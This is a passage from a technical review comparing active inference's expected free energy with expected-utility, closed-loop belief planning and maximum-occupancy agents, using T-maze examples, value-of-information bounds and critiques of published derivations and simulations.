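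They compared it with an agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle, the objective behind the four-room simulation of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues. This agent has no preferences over states and gets no credit for information. It maximises the discounted entropy of its own actions, which is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with every reward set to zero. Its value function satisfies

$$V(s,b)=\ln\sum_a\exp\left(\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s',b')]\right),$$

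with V = 0 in death. The agent avoids starving because a dead agent has only one action left, and so no entropy to gain. With more than about 15 units of energy it roamed between the sources. Below that it headed for food.

The two agents' lifespans were closest at d = 0.8, where their policies were also about equally random:

| Measure | Maximum occupancy | Active inference, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
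| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from a source | 42% | 22% |

None of the values of d that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tried let the active-inference agent both live as long and explore as widely as the maximum-occupancy agent. They conclude that maximum occupancy achieves exploration and survival together, whereas active inference trades one for the other.

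Part of this difference comes from the objectives. The active-inference agent's recursion adds no value for random choices, whereas the logarithm of a sum in the other agent's objective does, so that agent favors places where it can vary its actions with little loss.

The size of the difference is harder to interpret because it depends on the terminal cost. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote say they chose a value of 100 because it produces an agent that survives and still explores. But this isn't the agent that its stated preferences define, because it is penalised 13.8 nats for the step on which it dies and the equivalent of only 1 nat for each step it stays dead.

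They also say that the maximum occupancy agent has no parameter to tune. It does have a penalty for dying, though nobody sets it directly. Five actions can supply at most ln 5 = 1.61 nats of entropy per step, so a life is worth at most 161 nats with γ = 0.99, and at most 16 with γ = 0.9. A terminal penalty of 100 therefore makes dying roughly as bad for one agent as for the other when γ = 0.99. This is a reasonable way to compare how they move, but the similarity results from the values chosen.

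The consistent cost of 1,382 doesn't settle the comparison either. The policy depends on d times G, so raising the cost of death almost fourteenfold at the same d also makes the agent's choices far less random when they affect its survival. To give death the same weight as at d = 0.8 and a cost of 100, the agent would need a d of about 0.06, well below the range of 0.5 to 10 reported for survival and exploration.

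## Partial observation, information gain and the value of information

When part of the state is hidden, an agent can often achieve higher utility by first gathering information about it. Expected free energy includes an information gain term that rewards this directly. Discounted expected utility has no such term, but an agent that maximises it will still explore if it plans closed-loop over its beliefs.

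### What a cue is worth

In a simple T-maze, one upper arm gives a reward of 1 and the other −1, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the good one. The agent starts at the centre and has two moves. Once it enters an upper arm, it has to stay there, and the reward counts once, at the end. The lower arm holds a cue that always shows which upper arm is good.

Let p be the agent's probability that the good arm is on the left. With one move to go, entering the left arm has an expected reward of 2p − 1, entering the right arm has 1 − 2p, and staying out has 0. The value of the belief is the largest of the three:

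$$V(p)=\max\{2p-1,\;1-2p,\;0\}=|2p-1|.$$

This is 0 at p = 0.5 and 1 when the agent is sure. The agent will be sure after reading the cue, so a closed-loop planner values the visit at 1. An open-loop planner plans as if p will stay at 0.5, so it values the visit at 0.

The difference is the value of information, which here is 1. Wei takes the idea from Howard, who in 1966 defined it as the reward that a decision maker would give up to have an uncertainty resolved. For problems with several steps, Wei compares the closed-loop value V of taking action a with belief b with its open-loop value V_open. The immediate reward is the same in both, so only the future matters:

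$$V(b,a)-V_{\text{open}}(b,a)=\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[V(b'_o)\right]-V_{\text{open}}(\bar b')\right).$$

Here b′ₒ is the belief after seeing o, and b̄′ is the prediction before seeing it. This difference is the value of information, which is never negative because the agent can always ignore the observation.

In the maze, the reward comes one step after the cue, so with γ = 0.9 the cue is worth 0.9. If the walk from the cue to the good arm took k steps, the cue would be worth 0.9ᵏ, and for k ≥ 22 the agent would prefer an immediate, certain reward of 0.1. Unlike discounted utility, which weights information by when it pays off, a discounted G weights it by when the observation arrives.

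| First move | Open-loop utility | Closed-loop utility | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the centre | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter an upper arm | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Visit the cue | 0 | 1 | 0.693 |

Expected free energy assigns the cue an information gain of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. It assigns the same gain to an upper arm, because the reward or penalty there also shows which arm was good, even though the agent can't then leave the arm to use the information. An open-loop agent that picks the plan with the lowest G therefore has a reason to leave the centre, but no reason to read the cue rather than guess.

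In the simulation by Sajid and colleagues, the arms delivered the expected result only 98% of the time, so entering one gave 0.595 nats, 0.098 less than visiting the cue. Their agent also sampled plans in proportion to exp(−G), which further favored the cue because four of the ten plans began at the cue and only one began with each upper arm.

### Three different utility maximisers

Sajid and colleagues say that their utility maximiser was indifferent between the cue and the centre because it placed no value on information. But with their log preferences of 6 and −6, all ten plans have an expected utility of zero, so entering an arm immediately should have been just as good to it as either of those. It never did this in 50 trials, and the utilities they give don't explain why.

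They scored the agents separately, giving 5 points for reaching the cheese by way of the cue, 10 for going straight to it and −10 for missing it. A closed-loop agent that maximised these points would also visit the cue, because doing so earns 5 points and guessing earns 0 on average. An agent that could learn from one trial to the next would do better still. The cheese was on the left in 46 of the 50 trials, so always going straight there would score 420, compared with 250 for always reading the cue.

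Kuhn objects that expected utility theory ranks lotteries, and that "read the cue, then take the reward" is a lottery that yields 1 for certain. Guessing yields 1 or −1 with equal probability, so any agent that prefers more reward to less will read the cue. Kuhn's utility maximiser is closed-loop, while that of Sajid and colleagues is open-loop, and each argument is correct for the agent it describes. Kuhn's is the more natural reading of the theory, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not limit an agent to fixed sequences of moves. Because the simulation gave all three agents the same kind of planning, it is a fair test of what information gain adds to an open-loop planner, but not of expected utility.

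*Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, by Da Costa and colleagues, describes a third kind of utility maximiser in a maze with $1,000 rewards and penalties. This reward maximiser considers only the next step. Every location has an expected reward of zero, so it chooses one at random and stays in the middle a quarter of the time. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that a $1 penalty for staying in the middle would get it to move. An agent that considered both moves would need no penalty, since leaving the middle is already worth $1,000 more than staying and then guessing.

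Because the agent can correct a mistake in this maze, a closed-loop planner expects the same total reward whether it reads the cue first or tries an arm first. In units of $1,000, reading the cue first gives a guaranteed total of 1, and trying an arm first gives 2 or 0 with equal probability. Discounting doesn't break the tie, because the expected reward is 0 on the first step and 1 on the second either way. Information gain doesn't break it either.

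Risk aversion breaks the tie between the cue and the arm. Kuhn raises the total reward to a power c and shows that the agent prefers the cue whenever c is below 1. With a square root, the cue is worth 1 and the arm 0.71. An agent with exponential utility also prefers the cue if θ is negative but gambles if θ is positive. Da Costa and colleagues say that most people choose the cue. If so, concave utility can explain that choice without an information term.

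### Expected free energy as a reward on beliefs

To compare the two kinds of agent in general, Wei writes expected free energy as an ordinary decision problem whose states are beliefs. The reward and the change in belief are

$$r(b,a)=\mathbb{E}_{P(o'|b,a)}[\ln C(o')]+I(b,a),\qquad \bar b'(s')=\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s).$$

No observation enters the update, so the belief changes predictably, and a fixed sequence of actions does as well as any rule that chooses actions from projected beliefs. If C is built from rewards, the first part of r is an expected reward. The problem then differs from Kaelbling and colleagues' in that it adds information gain to the reward and projects beliefs open-loop.

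Wei proves that this reward is concave in the belief, because information gain is the entropy of the predicted observation, which is concave, minus the ambiguity, which is linear. When an observation reveals which of two hidden states is true, the gain is 0.693 nats at p = 0.5, 0.325 at p = 0.9 and zero at p = 1, so the agent earns most when it is most uncertain. The value function |2p − 1| is convex, as are the value functions of partially observed problems in general, so a utility maximiser does best when it is certain.

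This can give an agent a reason to make itself ignorant. If pressing a button reshuffles a deck of cards, an agent that minimises G can press it, look at the top card, gain ln 52 = 3.95 nats of information and press it again. Wei contrasts this with active sensing, which rewards an agent for how certain it is after looking, regardless of how certain it was before. That reward is convex, and an agent that already knows the card gains nothing by reshuffling.

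Information gain does limit how valuable an observation can be. For a single decision, Wei shows that

$$\text{value of information}\leq R_{\max}\sqrt{2I},$$

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. Over an unlimited discounted future, a similar bound with an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) limits the advantage of projecting beliefs closed-loop for one step. We can check the single-step bound for cues of different accuracy when the arms pay 1 and −1.

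| Accuracy of the cue | Value of information | Information gain | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.693 | 1.18 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.193 | 0.62 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.10 |

The bound is nearly exact for weak cues. A perfect cue is worth 1.44 units of reward per nat and a 55% cue is worth about 20 per nat, so no fixed conversion rate between nats and reward is right for both, even in the same maze. Information can also be worth nothing, so its value has no positive lower bound.

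### The regret bound

Wei's main theorem concerns regret, the expected discounted reward that an agent loses by not following the best closed-loop policy π*. It compares an open-loop reward maximiser with an agent that minimises G. Both update their beliefs as observations arrive, but plan as if no more will come:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{open}})\leq\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\frac{(\kappa+1)\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar I,$$

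$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_G)\leq\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\frac{(\kappa+1)\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar I-\frac{\kappa+1}{1-\gamma}\,\bar I.$$

Here Ī is the average information gain per step under the best policy. The number κ is an upper bound on the ratio of how often either agent encounters a given belief and action to how often the best policy does. The term ε measures how much worse the open-loop agent rates the best policy's actions than its own. The last term in the second line is the improvement that Wei attributes to information gain.

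The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Under the best policy, an observation must on average raise the expected reward by at least as much as it lowers the information gain still available.
- The agent that minimises G must rate the best policy's actions no worse, relative to its own, than the open-loop agent does.
- Every belief and action that the agents or the best policy encounter must offer at least 2 nats of information.

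The proof needs the 2 nats because √(2I) is no larger than I only from I = 2 upwards. Two hidden states can provide at most 0.693 nats, so the T-maze doesn't qualify. Providing 2 nats takes at least eight possibilities, and that much information must be available again at every step, which excludes problems where the agent eventually learns what it needs to know. Wei calls this setting pessimistic because in many problems the uncertainty soon disappears, and the three policies then differ little.

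The bounds are also very loose. With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1, κ = 1 and Ī = 2, they come to 360 for the open-loop agent and 320 for the agent that minimises G, before adding the shared first term, but no policy can lose more than 20 when rewards lie between −1 and 1. Since both figures are upper limits, the lower one doesn't show that the agent with the information term loses less.

The second bound fails when rewards are small. If R_max is 0.01 and the other numbers stay the same, the bound is below −34 even with the largest possible first term, which would mean that the agent beats the best policy. The proof subtracts the information bonus from the possible harm of open-loop planning, which is valid only if γR_max/(1 − γ) is at least 2, and the theorem doesn't state this condition. Wei's idea that information gain can make up for open-loop planning still holds in some problems, but the theorem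 is weak evidence that it holds in general.

### Stakes and useless facts

Unlike information gain, the value of information grows with the stakes. Suppose the upper arms give rewards of M and −M but open only for the second move. On its first move, the agent can read the cue or leave the maze with a guaranteed M/10. A closed-loop utility maximiser reads the cue whatever M is, because doing so guarantees a reward of M.

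An open-loop agent calculates an expected reward of 0 for reading the cue and then entering an arm. If it minimises G with the usual sum over steps, it also counts 0.693 nats at the cue and another 0.693 in the arm. With β = 1, it reads the cue only if M/10, the reward for leaving, is below 1.386, so it skips the cue when there is most to gain from it. At M = 10 it reads the cue and goes on to earn 10. At M = 100 it leaves with 10, although reading the cue first would have guaranteed 100.

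The agent makes the opposite mistake when the stakes are low. If M is 0.01 and the reward for leaving is 1, the agent still reads the cue, because 1.386 is more than 1, and so it earns 0.01 instead of 1.

Suppose the original maze, where the arms are open from the start, also has a side room with a face-down card from a shuffled deck. Turning the card over gives 3.95 nats of information. Nothing depends on the card, so the value of that information is zero. The open-loop agent that minimises G looks at the card first. It then has one move left and can only guess between the arms, so its expected reward is 0 when it could have been 1.

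### Why stronger preferences can make things worse

The usual way to stop information from distracting an agent is to increase β, since information gain has a weight of 1/β relative to reward. Wei concludes that an agent minimising expected free energy will follow the best policy with a suitable β. The maze with the card is a counterexample for open-loop agents. Every fixed plan in the maze has an expected reward of zero, and multiplying by β leaves it at zero, so the agent chooses the card at any β.

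A closed-loop agent with the same information term can be corrected by a large enough β. It scores the route through the cue at β + 0.693 and the route through the card at 3.95 + 0.693, so it reads the cue whenever β is above 3.95.

A larger β can make an open-loop agent do worse, as it did for the traveller at the fork. In the maze with the early exit and M = 1, the agent reads the cue and earns 1 as long as β/10 is below 1.386, or β is below about 13.9. With a larger β it leaves and earns 0.1. The information term had compensated for the planning that the agent doesn't do, and strong preferences outweigh that term. The earlier theorems about large β don't apply to this agent, because they assume that it sees the state.

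### Planning over beliefs

A better remedy is to let the agent work out what it would believe after each possible observation. In *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston and colleagues do this by applying their recursive expected free energy, which solved the traveller's problem at the fork, to beliefs instead of states:

$$\begin{aligned}
G(b,a)={}&D_{KL}\left(Q(s'|b,a)\,\|\,C(s')\right)+\mathbb{E}_{Q(s'|b,a)}\left[H[P(o'|s')]\right]\\
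&+\mathbb{E}_{Q(o'|b,a)}\left[\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|b')\,G(b',a')\right].
\end{aligned}$$

The belief b′ already takes the imagined observation into account, and π(a′|b′) is the probability that the agent would then take action a′. In the T-maze, the agent works out that it will go whichever way the cue indicates, so the reward at the end counts in favour of reading the cue.

They tested this with a simulated rat and a cue that was correct 95% of the time. The rat had 32 trials of two moves each, with log preferences of 2 for a reward and −2 for a shock. After the first couple of trials, the reward was always on the left, and the rat could learn this. In a second version, visiting the cue carried a penalty of 1 nat.

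| Agent | Free cue | Cue with a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans two moves, with information gain | Reads the cue until about trial 16, then goes straight to the reward | Switches at about trial 12 |
| Plans one move, with information gain | Switches at about trial 10 | Stays at the centre |
| Plans one move, without information gain | Sometimes stays at the centre and learns nothing | – |

A cue that is right 95% of the time gives at most 0.495 nats of information. This is less than the penalty of 1 for looking, so the one-move planner stays put. Information gain can compensate for a short horizon only when it exceeds that penalty.

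The comparison doesn't include an agent that plans two moves ahead without an information gain term. By the numbers Friston and colleagues give, such an agent would expect 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8 nats of log preference after reading the cue, or 0.8 after subtracting the 1 nat lost by reading it. Staying out or guessing is worth 0, so the agent would read the cue in both versions until it had learned where the reward was. Planning further ahead is therefore enough to solve the problem without the information term.

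Friston and colleagues say that, in a limiting case, their scheme matches Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, which also plans over future beliefs. They add that expected free energy makes the agent seek information beyond what its task requires. Wei sees this as the drawback, because closed-loop beliefs already make the reward part of the objective identical to that of the best policy, and adding the information term makes the two differ. The reward part already includes any reward the information can lead to, so the information term counts that benefit a second time.

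The exploratory term can therefore be dropped if the agent plans exactly, closed-loop, and far enough ahead to reach the rewards that the information leads to. How far that is depends on the problem; the T-maze requires at least two moves. In another of Friston and colleagues' simulations, a rat that knew the positions of all the shocks on an eight-by-eight grid got stuck behind a barrier when it planned one or three moves ahead, but found the shortest route to its goal when it planned four. The rat had nothing left to learn, so information gain could not have made up for planning too few moves ahead.

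Exact planning takes a lot of computation, which is the best argument for keeping the term. With the four actions and seven observations of Sajid and colleagues' maze, a closed-loop planner has to consider 28 branches per step, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ over ten steps, compared with about a million sequences for an open-loop planner. Friston and colleagues ignore any branch with a probability below 1/16. This makes longer horizons practical, but the agent then gives no weight to an alarm that sounds 5% of the time, however much depends on it.

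Wei describes another shortcut, QMDP, a method from the 1990s that assumes the agent will see the full state from the next step onwards. In the T-maze, QMDP assigns a value of 1 to both waiting at the centre and visiting the cue, because it assumes the agent will know the good arm either way. An open-loop planner assigns both a value of 0. Both methods therefore rate the cue no higher than waiting, and adding a bonus for information gain makes them rate it higher.

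Other methods supply that reason more selectively. Wei mentions a 1996 method for mobile robots that switches to reducing uncertainty when the robot's belief is too spread out. Flaspohler and colleagues proposed in 2020 that an agent should plan open-loop only where the value of information is low. Their method leaves the reward unchanged and concentrates computation where observations matter.

### When every action is equally informative

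In some partially observed systems, the agent cannot do anything to learn more. Koudahl and colleagues' result about linear-Gaussian systems is the main example. If the predicted position has variance P and the sensor adds noise of variance N, then in one dimension

$$I=\tfrac12\ln\left(1+\frac{P}{N}\right).$$

An added control leaves P alone, so with P = 4 and N = 1 the agent gains 0.805 nats whichever way it pushes.

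The observation is still valuable if the agent can make one more correction after reading the sensor. Suppose the final cost is the squared distance from a target. Without the reading, the expected cost is the variance, 4. With it, the variance falls to PN/(P + N) = 0.8, so the reading reduces the expected cost by 3.2. But this reduction is the same after any first push, so neither the value of information nor information gain affects which push is best. With known linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, an agent that scores fixed action sequences and replans after each observation already acts optimally.

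Information can affect the choice again if the sensor works better in some places than in others, as Corva's work on state-dependent noise shows. Let N be 1 near a lamp and 9 in the dark. A reading gives the agent 0.805 nats near the lamp and 0.184 in the dark, and lowers its cost by 3.2 and 1.23 respectively. A closed-loop planner would therefore accept a detour that adds up to 1.97 units of cost to reach the lamp. An open-loop reward maximiser would accept no detour, but with an information term it would accept one of up to 0.62/β. At β = 0.32 this limit is close to the closed-loop planner's, but only for these particular stakes.

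### Exploring a world whose rules are unknown

An agent may observe its state perfectly and still not know the probabilities of its actions' outcomes. We can treat these probabilities as a hidden, unchanging part of the state, which makes learning them another partially observed problem.

Suppose one path leads to food with a known probability of 0.6. A second path leads there with an unknown probability, and the agent considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Reaching the food gives a reward of 1, and the agent starts every attempt from the same place. After n successes in m attempts on the second path, it estimates that path's probability as (n + 1)/(m + 2). Backward induction over these estimates gives the following expected rewards.

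| Attempts left | Always take the known path | Try the unknown path first, then choose the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.43 |

With four attempts left, a utility maximiser tries the unknown path even though it expects to do worse on the first attempt, because it can keep using the path if it succeeds and go back if it fails. With three attempts left, it has too little time to benefit from trying the path. Discounting has a similar effect, because an agent that cares less about later rewards has less reason to experiment.

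The predictive entropy in G is a poor guide here. It is almost the same for both paths, at 0.693 nats for the unknown path and 0.673 for the known one. Of the 0.693 nats, only 0.193 is information about the unknown path's probability of success. The other 0.500 comes from randomness that no amount of experience would remove.

Novelty, the information about the model's parameters, is the useful part, and it can be added as a separate reward. An agent that looks one step ahead and maximises expected reward plus novelty/β scores the unknown path at 0.5 + 0.193/β, so it tries that path whenever β is below 1.93. But it would do so even on its last attempt, when it can no longer use what it learns. With a larger β, it would never try the path, even with a thousand attempts left.

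Friston and colleagues simulated this kind of learning on their eight-by-eight grid. The rat always saw which square it was on but did not know which squares would give it a shock. They removed its preference for any location and let it make 64 moves. With the novelty term, the rat visited nearly every square, but without it, the rat went back to its starting square after the first move and stayed there. By its own preferences, this second rat had no reason to move, because it had found a safe square and no other square could be better, though Friston and colleagues present its behavior as a failure to explore.

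They then gave the rat a goal at the centre and five runs of eight moves each. The rat planned four moves ahead, and within four runs it had learned enough about the shocks to take the shortest path to the goal. It also explored far less than before, keeping mostly to the squares that mattered for getting there.

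## Whether the exploratory term is derived or chosen

Proponents of active inference usually claim that an agent committed to minimising free energy must have the exploratory term, so nobody needs to add it by hand. This is a stronger claim than saying that the term makes up for short-sighted planning, which would make it one useful heuristic among several.

*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) reconstructs the usual argument and traces it to a 2015 paper by Friston and colleagues. The argument rests on the free energy principle, the claim that everything about an organism changes to minimise variational free energy.

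1. Whatever determines an organism's plans must also change so as to minimise free energy.
2. If an agent did not expect its plans to minimise free energy, it would choose plans that fail to do so, and the principle would not be true of it.
3. The agent must therefore expect to choose plans that minimise free energy in the future. It doesn't know what it will observe, so it has to minimise an expected value.

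The gap is in the third step. There is more than one way to extend free energy to observations the agent has not yet made, and the argument gives no reason to prefer the formula active-inference researchers use.

### The free energy of the future

For an observation o that the agent has already made, variational free energy is

$$F=\mathbb{E}_{Q(s|o)}\left[\ln Q(s|o)-\ln P(o,s)\right].$$

It compares the agent's belief after the observation with its model. It is also never lower than −ln P(o), the surprise of the observation. Millidge and colleagues argue that an extension to the future should keep both properties. They average over predicted observations and put the preferences in place of the model, which gives the free energy of the future:

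$$F_{\text{fut}}(a)=\mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s|a)}\left[\ln Q(s|o,a)-\ln C(o,s)\right].$$

Expected free energy has the same form, except that it contains Q(s|a), the belief before looking, where this formula has Q(s|o,a), the belief after looking. The average difference between their logarithms is the information gain, so

$$G(a)=F_{\text{fut}}(a)-I(a).$$

Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term in G is there "by construction" and does not come from variational inference.

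They also argue that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. If we write the preferences as a preferred sensor model C(o|s) multiplied by the predicted states, then

$$F_{\text{fut}}(a)=-\mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s|a)}\left[\ln C(o|s)\right]+I(a),$$

and information gain becomes a penalty. But this comparison changes the preferences along with the objective. For expected free energy, Millidge and colleagues write them as C(o)Q(s|o,a), which is a preference over observations. If we use that version in both places, the beliefs about the state cancel and F_fut is just −E[ln C(o)]. An agent that minimises it is an ordinary utility maximiser, which neither seeks nor avoids information for its own sake.

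With preferences over states, the free energy of the future does discourage looking:

$$F_{\text{fut}}(a)=D_{KL}\left(Q(s|a)\,\|\,C(s)\right)+H[Q(o|a)].$$

The pump is equally likely to be running or stopped, and the state preferences are 5/6 and 1/6. Looking at a blank wall scores 0.294. Looking at the lamp scores 0.987, whether the lamp is right 80% of the time or always, because the agent can't predict its colour in either case. The agent therefore looks at the wall, which has the lower score.

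Under full observation, both versions reduce to −E[ln C(s)]. The natural extension of free energy is then expected utility with no entropy bonus, so the agent is indifferent between a coin flip and either of its results if both results are equally good. An agent can therefore minimise free energy into the future without an exploratory term.

Millidge and colleagues also compare the two quantities as bounds on the expected surprise, −E[ln C(o)]. F_fut is an upper bound, so lowering it limits how large the surprise can be. Expected free energy over observations is a lower bound if the agent's beliefs are exact, so lowering it gives no such guarantee. The agent can lower G by finding more to learn while its expected surprise rises. In the pump example, the uncertain repair had the lower G but the higher expected surprise.

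### Matching the predicted future to the preferred one

Millidge and colleagues want to keep exploration but give it a better foundation. They start from the intuition that an agent should bring the future it predicts into line with the future it prefers. Their alternative, the free energy of the expected future, is the divergence between the two joint distributions:

$$D_{KL}\left(Q(o,s|a)\,\|\,C(o,s)\right)=\mathbb{E}_{Q(s|a)}\left[D_{KL}\left(P(o|s)\,\|\,C(o)\right)\right]-I(a).$$

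The first term on the right contains the average of ln P(o|s), which is minus the ambiguity. Everything else in the expression is in G too, so

$$D_{KL}\left(Q(o,s|a)\,\|\,C(o,s)\right)=G(a)-\mathbb{E}_{Q(s|a)}\left[H[P(o|s)]\right].$$

The alternative is expected free energy without the ambiguity term, which Kuhn also derived from bounded rationality. Under full observation the ambiguity is zero, so the two objectives assign the same value to every action, and both include the entropy bonus.

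The objectives can give different results when sensors are noisy. The next table shows how many nats each objective adds to the expected log preference when preferences are over observations.

| What the agent looks at | Free energy of the future | Expected free energy | Free energy of the expected future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A fair coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| A cue that is right 80% of the time | 0 | 0.193 | 0.693 |
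| A cue that is always right | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Millidge and colleagues say that their objective produces the same information-seeking as expected free energy, because both contain I(a). The table shows why this is wrong. Without the ambiguity penalty, the objective rewards noise as much as information, so the agent has no reason to prefer a perfect cue to a coin toss.

They also point out that their objective becomes variational free energy once the observation is known, so one formula can serve both perception and planning. Expected free energy lacks this property, but the free energy of the future has it too. Their objective and the free energy of the future differ by H[Q(o|a)], which is zero for a known observation, so this property doesn't settle whether an agent should seek or avoid unpredictable observations.

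### One definition or several

Even if expected free energy does not follow from variational free energy, its various forms might follow from one another. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* describes the unification problem as finding a single definition, together with a predicted and a preferred distribution, from which four common forms follow. Two of these are G_S and G_O, each written as a divergence plus ambiguity. The other two are the energy-minus-entropy form of G_S and the information-gain form of G_O. Since G_O is never larger than G_S, the G_O pair is a lower bound on the G_S pair.

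Starting from G_O, we get the information-gain form exactly and the other two as upper bounds. The paper argues that this recovers all four because minimising an upper bound also minimises the quantity below it. That claim is too strong, because minimising the state form and minimising the observation form led to different repairs for the pump. Starting from G_S, we get only the energy form, since the other two are lower bounds.

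Only G_S has a published justification. It comes from a 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston and assumes that the agent's future states will come to follow its preferences. The paper finds no rigorous justification in the literature for G_O, the form that has information gain as a separate term.

The link between the forms also restricts what an agent may prefer to observe, as it did with the pump's lamp. In the paper's example, a sensor identifies each of two states correctly 60% of the time, and the agent wants the first observation with probability 0.8. The matching preferences over states would be 2 and −1, which are not probabilities, even after rescaling. With this sensor, the preferred probability of the first observation must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. In general, the preferred distribution of observations must be a weighted average of the distributions that the individual states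 produce. An agent can prefer any distribution of observations only if each state has its own unmistakable observation.

An active-inference program can still use preferences over observations alone, but the translation into preferences over states fails, and the textbook's justification fails with it. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* considers preferences over states safer for this reason, but acknowledges that they can be hard to specify when a neural network learns its own representation of the states.

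Friston and colleagues (2023) offer a reply from physics. They consider systems with almost no random fluctuations, where the four forms agree and the ambiguity is close to zero. They still keep the ambiguity term in applications so that agents will look for unambiguous situations. That may be sensible design, but it means choosing the term for its effect on behaviour. If the transitions are also noiseless and the agent knows its starting state, the predictive entropy and the information gain vanish too, leaving only expected utility.

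### Putting the terms into the prior

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, a recent paper from Eindhoven University of Technology, obtains expected free energy from ordinary variational inference by changing the model instead of the objective. The construction has four steps.

1. Write a model P(o, s, a, φ) that predicts states and observations for each plan a, where φ stands for unknown parameters such as the location of a reward.
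2. Multiply it by the preferences C(s).
3. Multiply it by three further factors, which the paper calls epistemic priors.
4. Find the distribution q(o, s, a, φ) that minimises the variational free energy of this enlarged model.

The three factors are

$$\begin{aligned}
\tilde p(a)&\propto\exp\left(H[q(s|a)]\right),\\
\tilde p(s)&\propto\exp\left(-\mathbb{E}_{q(\phi|s)}\left[H[q(o|s,\phi)]\right]\right),\\
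\tilde p(o,s)&\propto\exp\left(D_{KL}\left(q(\phi|o,s)\,\|\,q(\phi|s)\right)\right).
\end{aligned}$$

They favour plans with unpredictable states, states with clear observations and observations that teach the agent something about φ. Free energy contains minus the logarithm of the model, so the first factor and the preferences together contribute the divergence term, the second factor contributes the ambiguity and the third subtracts the novelty. The result is

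$$F[q]=\mathbb{E}_{q(a)}[G(a)]+D_{KL}(q\,\|\,P)+\text{constant}.$$

The divergence of q from P, or complexity, keeps the agent's beliefs close to what its model predicts, but it doesn't make them equal. In a fully observed, one-step problem, the agent that minimises F over its beliefs about outcomes as well as over its plans gives action a the score

$$-2\ln\sum_s\sqrt{P(s|a)\,C(s)}.$$

This is a Rényi divergence of order 1/2, not G, and the two can rank actions differently. In the earlier choice between a sure reward of 1 and a ticket with a 10% chance of a reward of 5, with β = 1, the sure reward is better by 0.175 nats under G, which uses the real odds. Under the new score, the ticket is better by 2.14 nats, because the agent's compromise between prediction and preference gives the ticket an 80% chance of winning. The construction ranks actions by G only if q keeps the model's own transition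 probabilities.

### A correction for planning

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, rewrite the three factors as explicit entropies. If F_C is the free energy of the model with preferences but no epistemic priors, adding the priors gives

$$F_C+\sum_t\left(2H[o_t|s_t,\phi]-H[s_t|s_{t-1},a_t]-H[o_t|s_t]\right),$$

where all the entropies are averages under q. One copy of H[o|s, φ] is the ambiguity. The other copy, minus H[o|s], is the negative of the novelty. The remaining term rewards random transitions, and it adds up to the entropy of the path, not to the sum of the step entropies.

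Nuijten and colleagues then argue that these terms are not enough for planning. They add a correction that they take from a 2024 paper by Lázaro-Gredilla and others:

$$\sum_tH[a_t|s_{t-1}].$$

This correction penalises random choices. In the earlier example of two places with ten exits each, adding up the weights of plans led an agent to the worse place. With the correction, the agent scores each place by its best exit and goes to the better place at any β.

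They describe preferences plus this correction as maximising expected reward, which is true if q keeps the model's transition probabilities. If q is free, their own theorem implies that the agent maximises ln E[exp(βU)]. This is exponential utility with θ = β, so this agent would also buy the ticket.

To find the best q, Nuijten and colleagues pass messages between the parts of the model that describe successive time steps. The algorithm gives each corrected entropy its own auxiliary distribution and updates it along with the beliefs. Some of these distributions push the objective up and others push it down, so the usual convergence results don't apply. Nuijten and colleagues slow the updates to keep them stable, and tune how much they slow them for each environment.

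### Mazes, rocks and a frozen lake

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* compares versions of the free energy with preferences only, with preferences and the planning correction, and with preferences and epistemic priors. In a T-maze with a perfect cue and four moves, the agent with epistemic priors read the cue and found the reward in all 200 episodes. So did a sophisticated inference agent and an agent that minimised G over fixed plans. The agents using the first two versions never read the cue and found the reward in 48% and 52% of episodes.

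A harder test, the Reactivity Maze, has five squares in a ring, a cue and a safe exit. A dial runs from 0 to 4, and a move around the ring succeeds with probability equal to the dial's setting divided by 4. If the move fails, the agent goes to the safe exit and stays there. If the agent finishes on the ring with the dial at 4, its reward is 1 on the correct one of two goal squares and −1 on any other square. The safe exit gives a reward of 0.33. The cue reveals which goal square is correct but then puts the agent on a random square, so no fixed plan can specify the correct next move. Over 200 episodes, the agents did as follows.

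| Agent | Mean reward | Right goal | Safe exit | Read the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 0.33 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Preferences and planning correction | 0.18 | 17% | 64% | 0% |
| Preferences and epistemic priors | 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Sophisticated inference | 0.96 | 94% | 6% | 100% |
| G over fixed plans | 0.56 | 61% | 21% | 66% |

In the third environment, DoorKey, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the nine squares around it. The success rate was 4% with preferences only and 89% with either the planning correction or the epistemic priors. The paper concludes that the planning correction is necessary here, yet its formula for the agent with epistemic priors doesn't include that correction. The formula also omits the ambiguity factor, although the text says the agent has the full set, so it is unclear whether the experiments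 tested all three factors.

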